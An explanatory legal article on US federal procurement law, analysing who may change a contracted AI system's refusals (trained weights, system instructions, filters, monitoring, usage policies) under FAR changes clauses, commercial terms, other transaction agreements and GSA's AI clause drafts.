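# Who May Change an AI System's Safety Behavior After a Government Contract Is Awarded

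## Who can bind the government, and where an AI system's refusals come from

US government agencies buy AI systems by contract, and these systems come with limits. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, declines some requests, answers others in part and flags a few for human review. These limits are the system's safety behavior. The company that makes the model (the developer) sets most of them, usually with all its customers in mind. An agency may later want some limits removed, or may want to be sure that nobody removes them.

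This question became a public dispute in early 2026. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic, Claude's developer, insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the department may stop using Claude and look for a vendor with fewer conditions. Whether an agency can keep the product but change its behavior is a separate question, and the answer depends on who signs for the government and which part of the system produces the refusals.

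### Changing a signed contract

In a hypothetical case, a federal benefits agency buys a language model that its fraud investigators use to sort and summarize case files. The model refuses to assemble a profile of a named private person from public records and social media posts. The contractor resells the model, which a separate developer trains and updates. Six months into the contract, the head of the fraud unit emails the contractor to complain that the refusals are slowing down cases and asks it to remove them.

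The contract became binding at award, when the agency accepted the contractor's offer. Its specification sets out what the contractor must deliver, and the contractor set its price with that in mind. Changing the specification or any other term requires a modification. The Department of Energy's *Part 43*, the department's copy of the current federal rules on modifications, classifies them by who signs. The contractor and the contracting officer (the official with written authority to sign, change and end the contract) both sign a bilateral modification, while only the contracting officer signs a unilateral one. Agencies use unilateral modifications for administrative changes that don't affect either side's rights, such as a new paying office, and for termination notices and change orders. A change order relies on a changes clause, a term in most government contracts that lets the contracting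 officer order certain changes within the contract's general scope.

Under the standard clause for fixed-price contracts, if a change order raises or lowers the contractor's costs or the time the work takes, the contracting officer must adjust the price, the schedule or both. This is called an equitable adjustment. The fraud unit's adjustment could be small or very large, because switching off a filter may take minutes, while retraining a model is a substantial project. Contracting officers are supposed to settle the price before they sign a change order if they can do so without harming the government's interest, so the fraud unit would normally know the cost before the change was ordered.

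Even a new procurement regulation does not automatically change a signed contract. The Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), its copy of the general federal purchasing rules, allows contracting officers to add a later rule to an existing contract at their discretion and "with appropriate consideration", meaning in return for something of value.

### Why the contracting officer's signature matters

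The head of the fraud unit can sign none of this. Under the same Part 1, only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government, and each of them holds a certificate of appointment on which the agency must write any special limits on that person's authority. The official who talks to the contractor every week is often somebody else, the contracting officer's representative, who monitors the work and has no power to change price, quality, delivery or any other term. Part 43 goes further and forbids other government staff to direct, or even encourage, a contractor to do work that ought to go through a modification. If removing the refusals is work of that sort, the fraud chief's email breaks the rule. (Courts and boards have a separate body of decisions on contractors who obey such emails.)

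These provisions belong to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying, which is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council began posting replacement text for agencies to adopt before formal rulemaking. By September 2026 nearly all agencies had adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and the council had started eight of its 12 planned formal rulemakings. Part 1 was in an earlier batch, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

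Two wordings are in circulation. Under the codified version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), contracting officers bind the government "only to the extent of the authority delegated to them", and information about the limits of that authority must be readily available to the public. The replacement section keeps the substance of the limit on authority but drops the sentence about public availability. This makes it slightly harder for contractors to check an officer's authority, which is their responsibility, though the change appears to be editorial tidying.

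The best-known statement of that burden comes from a case about Idaho wheat. In March 1945, farmers in Bonneville County applied for federal crop insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee, which acted as agent for the government's insurance corporation, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres over winter wheat. The committee wrongly told them the entire crop was insurable. A regulation published that February in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, had excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay. A jury and then Idaho's Supreme Court sided with the farmers, on the theory that a private insurer would be bound by what its agent knew and said.

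Justice Frankfurter (1947), in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill*, wrote for the five-justice majority that reversed the judgment for the farmers. He granted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agent, and he assumed that they could have recovered from a private company. But anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that its agent is acting within his authority, even when the agent does not know his own limits. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, and complained that people dealing with the government had to "turn square corners" while the government did not. His objection is reasonable for farmers but weaker for a software company with a legal department.

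An agent can bind the United States only with actual authority, which must be granted by someone with the power to grant it. Apparent authority, which rests on how things look to an outsider, can bind a private company but not the United States. In a 1980 decision, the Fifth Circuit called it well established that no agreement binds the federal government "unless the agent acts within his actual authority". A later court cited that decision together with the Second Circuit's *United States v. Zenith-Godley Co., Inc* (1961).

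*Merrill* concerned a claim for money based on a mistaken assurance, so it does not match the fraud unit's email exactly, but its principle is broad. If the contractor removes the refusals because the fraud chief asked, it may be departing from its contract without the government's agreement. If the fraud chief had instead promised that the refusals would stay permanently, the contractor could not have held the agency to that promise either.

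In the invented case, as in real ones, the contracting officer can direct the contractor but not the developer, which has signed nothing with the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude in roughly this way, through the software company Palantir since November 2024 and through other partner platforms. A reseller that accepts a change order still has to persuade the developer to carry it out, under whatever agreement the two companies have.

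### Where a refusal comes from

If the contracting officer agrees with the fraud unit, someone must then find out what is causing the refusals. The court's opinion lists three protections in the public version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers accept. It helps to divide these further and to add the instructions an application supplies, because different people can change each part.

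The deepest layer is the trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A refusal at this level can't simply be switched off. Somebody has to train the model further or replace it, then test again, because training that removes one refusal can weaken others. Developers do this for big customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced a custom set of models built on feedback from government users, and TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that the company had modified them to "refuse less" when handling classified data.

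System instructions are much easier to change. They are text that an application's builder places before every conversation to tell the model what its job is and what to avoid, and editing them takes minutes. But deleting an instruction reliably removes only the refusals it created. If the fraud unit's model learned in training not to profile private people, a new instruction to do so may have no effect.

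Filters are separate from the main model. They are often small AI models called classifiers, which read a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and block what they recognize as harmful. Whoever runs the servers can adjust a filter or turn it off for a single customer. In account monitoring, which is slower, someone reviews a customer's traffic over days or weeks and may warn the customer or suspend the account. The investigators would notice a lost login rather than a refusal. Changing the monitoring means exempting the account from review or altering what triggers a suspension.

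The usage policy, finally, is a document and blocks nothing on its own. A model may comply with a request that the policy forbids or refuse one that it permits. Changing the policy takes a new text or an addendum. Claude Gov has such an addendum, which lifts some of the restrictions on civilian customers. Anthropic said in the California case that the remaining terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An addendum for the fraud unit would be quick to draft, but the model would keep refusing until somebody changed the model itself.

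Who can access each layer depends on where the system runs. In a hosted deployment, the developer runs the system on servers it controls. In a government cloud, a cloud provider runs it in an environment the government has cleared for sensitive work. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI among the options. In an on-premises deployment, the system runs on the agency's own machines. This is a typical division of control, though the parties can agree on another.

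| Layer | Hosted by the developer | Government cloud | On the agency's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Developer | Developer trains, cloud provider stores | Developer trains, agency holds a copy |
| System instructions | Agency or contractor, on top of any the developer adds | Agency or contractor | Agency or contractor |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Cloud provider or developer | Agency or contractor |
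| Account monitoring | Developer | Cloud provider or agency | Agency |
| Usage policy | Developer writes it and can check on compliance | Developer writes it and depends on others to check | Developer writes it and mostly cannot check |

Two company statements from 2026 describe nearly opposite arrangements. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety systems, updates the classifiers itself and keeps "full discretion" over both. In an April filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. It also said that the Pentagon can test the models before deployment.

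OpenAI wanted to show that it had kept control because it was defending a new military deal to the public. Anthropic was contesting a designation that treated it as a potential saboteur, so it wanted to show that it had no control. The two accounts are still compatible because they concern different deployments.

The party that can technically change an AI system's refusals may therefore not be the one with contractual authority to do so. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, its technical staff could delete a system instruction that produces a refusal. If the contract leaves those instructions to the agency, the deletion requires no contract modification, since nobody is ordering the contractor to do anything. A developer that hosts the model could remove the same refusal in a routine update, also without a signed modification. Whether either of them has broken the contract depends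 on whether the refusal was part of it.

### When a refusal is part of the specification

The clearest case is a stated requirement. Suppose the specification requires the system to decline to compile profiles of named private individuals. The contractor must then deliver that refusal, just as it must deliver uptime or response speed. If the developer's update weakens the refusal, the contractor is out of compliance even though a different company made the change. The fraud chief's wish conflicts with the same requirement. Contracting officers are responsible for ensuring compliance with the contract's terms, so the proper course is to change the requirement through a contract modification. Whether the contracting officer can do that alone depends on the wording of the changes clause. A requirement like this can also leave the layer unspecified, so that the contractor may meet it by training,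 by a filter, or by both.

A contract can also govern an AI system's behavior by incorporating another document, which means naming the document and making it part of the agreement. The decision in *Merrill* rested partly on incorporation. The farmers' application form made the wheat regulations, "including any amendments thereto", part of their insurance contract, so they had agreed to a text they had never read and to its future versions.

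In AI purchases, the incorporated document is often the developer's usage policy. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that when the government buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the default starting point. Some agencies order through a Schedule contract, a standing contract of the General Services Administration (GSA) that many agencies use. They inherit the terms GSA negotiated and generally cannot override them. If the benefits agency bought its model that way, its own contracting officer may be the wrong person to ask for a change to the terms.

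The agency's obligations then depend on which version of the document the contract incorporates. If it incorporates the policy "as amended", the developer can change those obligations by editing a web page, at least in theory. If it incorporates the version from a particular date, later edits don't affect the contract. The published wording of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement cites a directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, and the company maintains that the agreement holds the government to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Tillipman thinks the dated citation supports that reading but finds it inconclusive without the language that incorporates the directive.

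A usage policy consists mostly of promises by the customer. If the contract incorporates a policy that bans profiling, the agency's fraud unit would breach the contract by profiling people. But if the model started to comply with profiling requests after an update, the agency would probably have no grounds for complaint, because nobody had promised that the model would refuse them. Technical documentation that describes how the model behaves is more likely to contain such a promise, if the contract incorporates it.

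Often the contract will have no term covering the refusal, which is just a feature of the product as sold. In that case the contractor hasn't promised to keep the refusal, but the agency hasn't bought its removal either. The fraud unit is in effect asking for a different product. Tillipman notes that sellers of commercial AI need not give the government broader usage rights than other customers get. The government can ask for more, but the contractor has to agree and often wants something in return.

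An "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the system for any purpose the law permits, does not obviously change this. Tillipman writes that if OpenAI's safety systems blocked a lawful use, which provision controls would depend on contract language that nobody has published. If the contract doesn't settle the question, the contractor can argue that it permitted every lawful use without promising that the product could serve every lawful purpose.

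That argument works best for refusals in the trained weights, which came with the product. It is weaker for a filter that the vendor runs day to day, because the agency can reply that the vendor sold it a right and is now preventing it from using that right. So if the fraud unit's contract had such a term, it would matter a good deal whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier on the developer's servers, though the two may look the same to the investigators.

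## What the changes clauses say, by type of contract

Suppose the benefits agency's contracting officer agrees with the fraud unit and wants the model to stop refusing profile requests. The FAR has different versions of the changes clause for different kinds of purchase, and they vary widely in how much power they give the officer to order this unilaterally. The officer has almost no such power under a commercial contract, which is the most common way for agencies to buy AI.

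### Fixed-price contracts

FAR 52.243-1 is the basic changes clause for fixed-price contracts for goods. In the Department of Energy's copy of the current text, the contracting officer may at any time issue a written order, within the scope of the contract, that changes the method of shipment or packing, the place of delivery, or any drawings, designs or specifications "which require special manufacturing of supplies for the Government".

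Under the special-manufacturing condition, an agency that orders a generator built to its own drawings can revise the drawings. It can't use the basic clause to change a generator it picked from a catalog, because the manufacturer runs one production line for all its customers and shouldn't have to rebuild it for one. A general-purpose language model is like the catalog generator because the developer trained it for all its customers, so the contracting officer can't use the basic clause to change what the model refuses.

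Alternate I, the version for services, is much broader. It lets the officer change the description of the services and when and where the contractor performs them, and nothing has to be specially made for the government. If the contractor's job is to run a model and return its answers, running it without the profiling filter is arguably a new description of the service. Alternate II, for contracts that combine services and goods, includes both lists. Alternate III covers professional services, such as a consultancy that configures a model and writes its system instructions. It lets the officer change "the services to be performed", with no list of subjects.

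A lot can therefore depend on whether a hosted model counts as goods or a service, which the changes clauses don't address. An agency with a subscription never receives a copy of the model; the contractor runs it on a server and sends back text, which looks like a service. An agency that installs a copy on its own machines has something closer to goods. In a dispute, the first thing to check would be which version of the clause is in the contract, because the contracting officer had to choose one before award.

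A model built only for government customers is harder to classify. Claude Gov is specially made for the government in the everyday sense, but Anthropic designed it, and an agency that buys access to the finished model has not specified how it should be built. The contracting officer would have a stronger case for ordering a change if the contract's specification had set the behavior that the developer then trained into the model. A practical obstacle is that several agencies may share one model, so an order from one contracting officer would change it for the others unless the developer kept a separate copy.

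The basic clause fits best when the agency has ordered a custom fine-tune, a modified copy of an existing model made by training it further on examples chosen for a particular customer. If the benefits agency wrote the specification for that copy, the officer can revise the specification and the contractor has to train again. The change order would still cover only what the contractor made to the agency's specification. If a standard filter sits in front of the fine-tuned model, it could still block the profile even after the model has been retrained to write it.

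The services version also offers a speculative, indirect way to change the model's safety behavior. The officer may change the place of performance, so might be able to order the contractor to move the model from the developer's servers to a government cloud, where the developer could lose control of the filters. The developer's license would still restrict how the agency may use the model, and the contractor could object that moving a model is a different job from relocating staff to another office.

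Once the contracting officer issues a valid order, the contractor has to carry it out even if the two sides can't agree on a price. The contractor has 30 days from receiving the order to assert its right to an equitable adjustment, although the officer may consider a later proposal submitted before final payment if the facts justify it. The side effects of retraining a language model may appear only after months of use, when this deadline has passed. When the parties settle the adjustment, the officer should obtain a release in which the contractor gives up further claims arising from the same facts. The standard release has a blank for exceptions, and a contractor that has just trained a model to stop refusing a type of request would be wise to use it to cover side effects that have not yet appeared.

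An agency's contracting officer usually can't sign a modification that will raise the cost until someone has certified that the funds are available.

### Cost-reimbursement and hourly contracts

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, and often a fee, instead of a set price. Agencies use these contracts for work whose cost is hard to predict, which could include developing a new model. The changes clause, FAR 52.243-2, covers the same subjects as the fixed-price clause and has similar alternates for services. An adjustment can change the estimated cost, the schedule, the fixed fee and other affected terms.

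Its condition on specifications says the goods must be specially manufactured for the government "in accordance with the drawings, designs, or specifications". This makes it clearer than the shorter fixed-price wording does that a model the developer designed by itself for government customers doesn't qualify. Under the fixed-price wording, someone could argue that a specification demanding a model without refusals itself requires special manufacturing. That reading is probably wrong, because it would let an officer turn any standard product into a custom one. The law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* lists plain-language revision among the overhaul's general changes, and the shorter wording looks like an example of it.

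The version for research and development (Alternate V) doesn't have this condition, so the officer may change any drawings, designs or specifications. But agencies don't have to put a changes clause in a research contract.

The main difference from a fixed-price contract is that the contractor's duty to continue ends at the funding limit. Suppose a contractor has spent $1.9 million of an estimated $2 million when the officer orders a retraining job that will cost $400,000. The contractor must begin the job, but may stop when spending reaches $2 million unless the officer signs a modification that raises the estimate. A change order does not raise the estimate automatically, so the officer can't use one to make the contractor finance work beyond it.

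For hourly contracts, FAR 52.243-3 lets the officer change the things covered by the clauses for goods and services, plus the amount of government property that the contractor uses. The officer adjusts the hourly rates, the ceiling price or the schedule to match. An order to spend 40 more hours rewriting and testing system instructions would fall well within this clause.

### Commercial contracts

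These clauses don't apply to most chatbot purchases. The Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), its copy of the commercial purchasing rules, requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these are available to meet their needs. The contract must then include FAR 52.212-4, which allows changes to the terms and conditions "only by written agreement of the parties". The contracting officer can propose that the contractor remove the chatbot's refusals, but the contractor may decline or set a price for doing so.

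The officer can't easily get around this by adding the fixed-price changes clause to the contract. Part 12 has a closed list of clauses for commercial purchases, and the standard changes clauses aren't on it. Adding one requires an approved deviation or an instruction in the agency's own supplement to the FAR. Part 12 does allow agencies to tailor the written-agreement rule itself, because only the paragraphs that carry out statutes are protected from tailoring. But the tailoring must reflect customary commercial practice. Software customers usually can't redesign a vendor's product by written order, so an agency would struggle to justify giving itself that power.

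The changes clause is the same in commercial contracts paid by the hour. FAR Part 12 forbids cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial purchases but permits hourly ones for some services. The hourly version of FAR 52.212-4 replaces the paragraphs on inspection, payment and termination but keeps the one on changes.

The rule dates from at least 2002, when the Code of Federal Regulations had it in the same words at paragraph (c). Lawyers still often cite it as 52.212-4(c), though the overhauled clause moves it to paragraph (d). Both letters will be in use for some time. At the Commerce Department, for instance, Olivia Bradley's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* put much of the replacement text into effect on January 15, 2026, but for several parts of the FAR it let contracting officers decide whether to amend clauses in contracts they had already awarded. The comment period for a permanent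 version of Part 12 ends on October 19, 2026, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, which gives no date for a final rule.

The officer could also argue that the refusal is a defect, though the argument is weak in this case. A commercial contractor may deliver only items that conform to the contract, and the government can require repair or replacement "at no increase in contract price". The contractor also warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. If that purpose were compiling background profiles for fraud investigations, a model that won't compile them would arguably be unfit, and the contractor would have to fix it at its own expense. But the fraud unit bought its model to sort and summarize case files, and the model does both.

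The contracting officer partly decides whether a product counts as commercial. Under the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, the officer generally has to formally determine that a product is commercial for purchases above a dollar threshold. The more a developer customizes a model for one agency, the harder it is to classify it as commercial, and the more likely the contract is to have a clause that lets the officer change the model without the developer's agreement.

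### How the usage policy enters, and which document prevails

Under Part 12, an agency must buy commercial software under the license that the vendor customarily offers the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The parties attach the license to the contract as an addendum, and the government should have only the rights it grants. An AI developer's license usually requires customers to follow the developer's usage policy, so the policy becomes part of the contract too.

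The agency may then hold several documents that contradict one another. FAR 52.212-4 ranks them, and the higher one prevails:

1. the schedule of supplies or services, which lists what the agency is buying
2. the paragraphs of the commercial clause on disputes, payment, invoices and a few legal requirements
3. other contract clauses
4. addenda, which is where the software license belongs
5. provisions carried over from the solicitation
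6. the remaining paragraphs of the commercial clause, including those on changes and warranty
7. other documents, exhibits and attachments
8. the specification

The overhauled clause doesn't mention licenses in the fourth rank, though a GSA (2018) rule for that agency's own version did so expressly.

The specification ranks last, so it is an unreliable place to control an AI system's behavior. If the fraud unit's specification called for profiles of named people and the usage policy in the license addendum prohibited them, the policy would prevail. Similarly, if an agency wrote a refusal into the specification but the license let the developer modify the service at any time, the license would prevail, assuming the two really conflict. The same sentence would outrank the license if it were in the schedule of supplies or services.

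The written-agreement rule ranks only sixth, two places below the license. If the license lets the developer revise its usage policy by posting a new version online, the developer could argue that the license outranks the written-agreement rule, or that the two don't conflict because the agency agreed in writing to future versions when it signed. The agency could reply that nobody can agree in writing to a text that doesn't exist yet. The clause doesn't settle which argument is right. In the Federal Register (2019), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complained that the ranking was "not clear on prevailing terms" and could allow a vendor's agreement to override the contract.

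EPA addressed this problem by writing its own version of the clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items (FAR Deviation)* (2021). After award, a vendor may revise its terms alone only if the revision isn't material. A material revision needs a bilateral modification. A revision is material if it changes the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the overall level of service or limits another right in the contract. A new ban on profiling would clearly be material. Unless the contract allows it, the vendor also can't suspend the government's rights because it believes the agency has broken the vendor's usage policy. It has to keep performing and bring a claim. Suspending an account is therefore a risky way for an AI developer to enforce a usage policy at EPA.

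These provisions cover the vendor's terms and don't directly cover its model. A developer that leaves the usage policy untouched but ships an update that refuses more requests has revised no terms. EPA would have to show that the new model no longer conforms to some other part of the contract. (GSA has its own rules on vendors' terms, and its AI clause deals with updates more directly.)

The FAR itself invalidates only license terms that would make the government indemnify someone without legal authority, not restrictions on use. The written-agreement rule and the limits on official authority do give the agency some protection against pop-up terms. If a new usage policy appears on an investigator's screen with an "I agree" button, the investigator cannot amend the contract by clicking it.

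### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a contract in the everyday sense, but the FAR doesn't apply to it. The Defense Department uses these agreements for research, prototypes and some production, including prototype work with several AI developers in 2025. Congress grants the authority to use them agency by agency, so a military fraud office could use one, while a civilian benefits agency with the same problem might be unable to.

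An other transaction has no changes clause unless the parties write one. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply either, according to the Defense Department guide cited in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026). Under that statute, a contractor with a claim takes it first to the contracting officer, whose decision the contractor can appeal. The usual disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working in the meantime. The remedy is usually money, and it tends to arrive long after the event. Parties to an other transaction may copy these procedures into their agreement but don't have to.

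The parties' negotiated terms fill the gap, within the limits of federal law. The agreement might let a government official direct changes to the model's behavior, or leave the developer in sole charge of its safety systems. If it has no term on changes, the likely default is the ordinary rule of contract law that neither side can change the agreement alone. The developer can then refuse to remove the filter. It also has no automatic duty to keep working during a dispute, except as it promised, so a disagreement over refusals could cause an interruption in service that the FAR's standard clauses are designed to prevent.

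An agency can use this freedom to secure broad usage rights, and a developer can use it to embed restrictions, as Tillipman pointed out in Washington Technology. Both sides therefore need to foresee the problem before they sign. A fixed-price contract for services contains an answer to the fraud office's question even if nobody thought about refusals when signing it, but an other transaction may not.

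### When the developer is behind another company

In the running case, the contractor is a reseller and cannot change the model itself, although the discussion so far has assumed it could. The government has no contract with the developer, so a change order can affect the developer only through its agreement with the reseller. That agreement may be an ordinary commercial one, and Tillipman notes that its rights and remedies can differ from those in the government's contract.

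When an agency buys an AI system through a reseller, the reseller passes on the developer's license and usage policy as an addendum that binds the agency. The agency's change orders, however, bind only the reseller. The standard changes clauses impose duties on "the Contractor" and have no mechanism for directing a supplier to redesign its product. A contracting officer may therefore be unable to get a refusal removed from the system, even though the termination paragraph in commercial contracts obliges the contractor to make its suppliers and subcontractors stop work.

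A reseller may be ordered to make a change that the developer refuses to make. Suppose the fraud unit has a fixed-price services contract and the officer issues a valid order. The reseller must proceed with the contract as changed, but the developer won't retrain the model or waive its policy. The reseller could argue that the failure was beyond its reasonable control, which is an excuse in many government contracts. The agency would reply that the reseller chose its supplier and could have negotiated a right to pass on changes. The agency has the better argument if the reseller knew from the start that its contract allowed such orders.

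The reseller may also be able to stop the refusals without the developer's help. If the refusals come from the reseller's own system instructions, the reseller can delete those instructions. If the contract is for a capability and doesn't name a model, the reseller can send profile requests to another company's model that doesn't refuse them. Neither option works when the agency bought a named model and the refusal is in that model's weights.

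### The fraud unit's order under each arrangement

The table applies when the contracting officer has given the instruction in writing, the instruction is within the scope of the contract, and no term already entitles the agency to a model without the refusal.

| Arrangement | Who may order the change | Whose consent is needed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, goods, standard model | Nobody alone | Contractor's | Whoever the parties agree on, normally the agency |
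| Fixed price, goods, fine-tune made to the agency's specification | Contracting officer | Nobody else's | Agency, through an equitable adjustment |
| Fixed price, services | Contracting officer, if removing the refusal changes the description of services | Nobody else's | Agency, through an equitable adjustment |
| Cost-reimbursement, model made to the agency's specification | Contracting officer | Nobody else's, up to the funding limit | Agency, through reimbursed costs and any change in the fee |
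| Commercial contract | Nobody alone | Contractor's, in writing | Whoever the parties agree on, normally the agency |
| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Both sides', if the agreement is silent | Whoever the agreement names |
| Any of these through a reseller | As above, but the order binds only the reseller | Developer's too, if only it can make the change and the subcontract doesn't oblige it to | Agency pays the reseller as above; the subcontract decides what the developer gets |

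An agency that expects to want changes later would prefer a contract type that lets the contracting officer act alone, but the purchasing route has usually determined the contract type before the question comes up. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology why that route so often leads to the vendor's terms. Many agencies add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an office software agreement they already have instead of buying AI separately, so the AI falls under that agreement's terms. To change a term about refusals, the agency would have to reopen the deal for its email and word processing too.

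A negotiated procurement under FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most room to write its own terms on usage rights and governance. It is slow and expensive, so agencies tend to avoid it when they want AI quickly. Tillipman adds that the commercial route makes it harder for the government to obtain audit rights, transparency about the system and protection for the agency's data.

These routes can overlap. Under the Department of Energy's Part 12, a commercial purchase above $9 million normally uses the commercial rules together with the procedures for negotiated proposals or sealed bids, and the commercial rules take precedence where they are inconsistent. An agency could therefore spend months negotiating a large AI contract under Part 15 and still end up with a contract that can't be changed without the contractor's written agreement. The agency can negotiate what the system will refuse to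 do before award, but this doesn't by itself give the contracting officer any power to change those refusals afterward.

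## What GSA's AI clause says about refusals and model updates

Many agencies order through GSA's Schedule contracts, so a clause GSA writes can govern other agencies' AI purchases. One GSA rule limits how vendors may revise their written terms after award. In September 2026, GSA added a clause for AI systems that also covers changes to the model. The first public draft went much further and would have required developers to turn off many of their refusals for federal customers.

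### The older rule on vendors' terms

GSA replaces parts of the standard commercial clause with its own text. Lawyers know the paragraph on vendors' terms as 552.212-4(w) of the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), the agency's supplement to the FAR. In July 2026, GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, moved it to paragraph (v) and made the new text mandatory from October 19 (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

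GSA's paragraph on vendors' terms uses the same test as EPA's deviation. A contractor may revise its terms on its own if the revision isn't material, but a material revision needs a bilateral modification. The FAR's ranking of documents leaves open the argument that a license letting the developer post new policies outranks the written-agreement rule. That argument fails under a GSA contract because GSA ranks its paragraph second and the license third, and treats the paragraph as if the vendor had written it into the license.

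If the developer of the fraud unit's model posts a new usage policy that forbids profiling named private individuals, that is a material revision, so it doesn't bind the agency until the agency's contracting officer signs a contract modification. Correcting a typo or rewording an existing ban wouldn't require a modification.

A revision that the developer presents as a clarification is harder to classify. For example, the old policy might prohibit "unlawful surveillance", and the developer might add a note that it regards building profiles from social media as surveillance. The agency would call this a new limit. A companion clause in Koses' memo, 552.232-78, could help the developer a little, because under it a term is material only if it "significantly" changes the government's rights. But that clause is written for purchases under other parts of the FAR, and paragraph (v), which is written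 for commercial purchases, has no such qualifier.

The rule, read literally, also covers a developer that relaxes its policy, because relaxing it changes the government's rights too. An agency is unlikely to object, and the model would still refuse whatever it refused before.

The limits on enforcement also match EPA's. Unless the contract allows suspension, a developer whose account monitoring catches investigators compiling profiles can't lock them out. It is less clear whether the developer may block individual requests. A filter that came with the product probably defines what the agency bought, but one that the developer adds for a single agency during a dispute looks much more like a suspension.

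As at EPA, none of this covers the model itself. If an update makes the model decline to summarize case files that contain medical records, or makes it refuse less, no term has changed. The definition of a material revision includes terms that lower the "overall level of service", but model weights are not terms. Unless the contract specifies the behavior elsewhere, the older rule gives the agency no say over either change.

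### The March draft's ban on refusals

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that GSA used the comment process for updates to its Schedule contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking. GSA planned to include the clause in the next update, Refresh 31, and set a March 20 deadline for comments. On March 19 it extended the deadline to April 3 and took the clause out of Refresh 31, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

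GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract, much like the "any lawful use" term that a Pentagon memo required in defense contracts. Under that license, the system could not refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft stated that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

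The effect on the fraud unit would have depended on what caused the refusals. If a filter on the developer's servers or a system instruction blocked the profile requests, the developer would have had to remove it for this customer. If the model had learned to refuse in training, it could have kept refusing, and the contractor would have had no duty to fix it. This would have given developers a reason to train refusals into the weights, where the ban had little effect. GSA presumably wanted them to rely more on filters instead, since developers can adjust those for a single customer.

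The draft didn't define "discretionary". A refusal that a statute requires is clearly not discretionary, but statutes require very few of a commercial model's refusals. Read literally, the ban would have covered a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents, as long as the government employee asking had a lawful purpose. A government chemist may well have a lawful purpose, but the filter can't check that, and it also protects against stolen accounts and careless users.

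The last paragraph of the March draft let the parties to a particular order "bilaterally supplement or revise" the license paragraph, so a contracting officer and a contractor could have agreed to keep some refusals. But the contractor would have needed the agency's consent to keep a filter, whereas under an ordinary commercial contract the agency needs the contractor's consent to have one removed.

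The same draft required contractors to warn the government when a change weakened the system's safety guardrails. This requirement is consistent with forbidding a developer's refusals if the aim was for the government to decide which guardrails it wanted.

### What GSA dropped

On June 17 GSA published a revised clause in the Federal Register, with comments due by August 3. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described its subject as safeguarding data within large language models, which is narrower than the March draft's "AI systems". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors. For example, the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, and contractors could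 keep trade secrets out of the documentation they must provide.

GSA issued the final clause in late September. Will (2026) described it in detail in the FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, but mentioned neither an "any lawful" license nor a ban on refusals. Those were the most striking terms of the March draft, so their omission from the article strongly suggests that GSA removed both. This isn't proof, so a contractor should still check the license paragraph in its own copy.

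| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Ideological content | Contractor must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | Same ban without the example | Ban mostly gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

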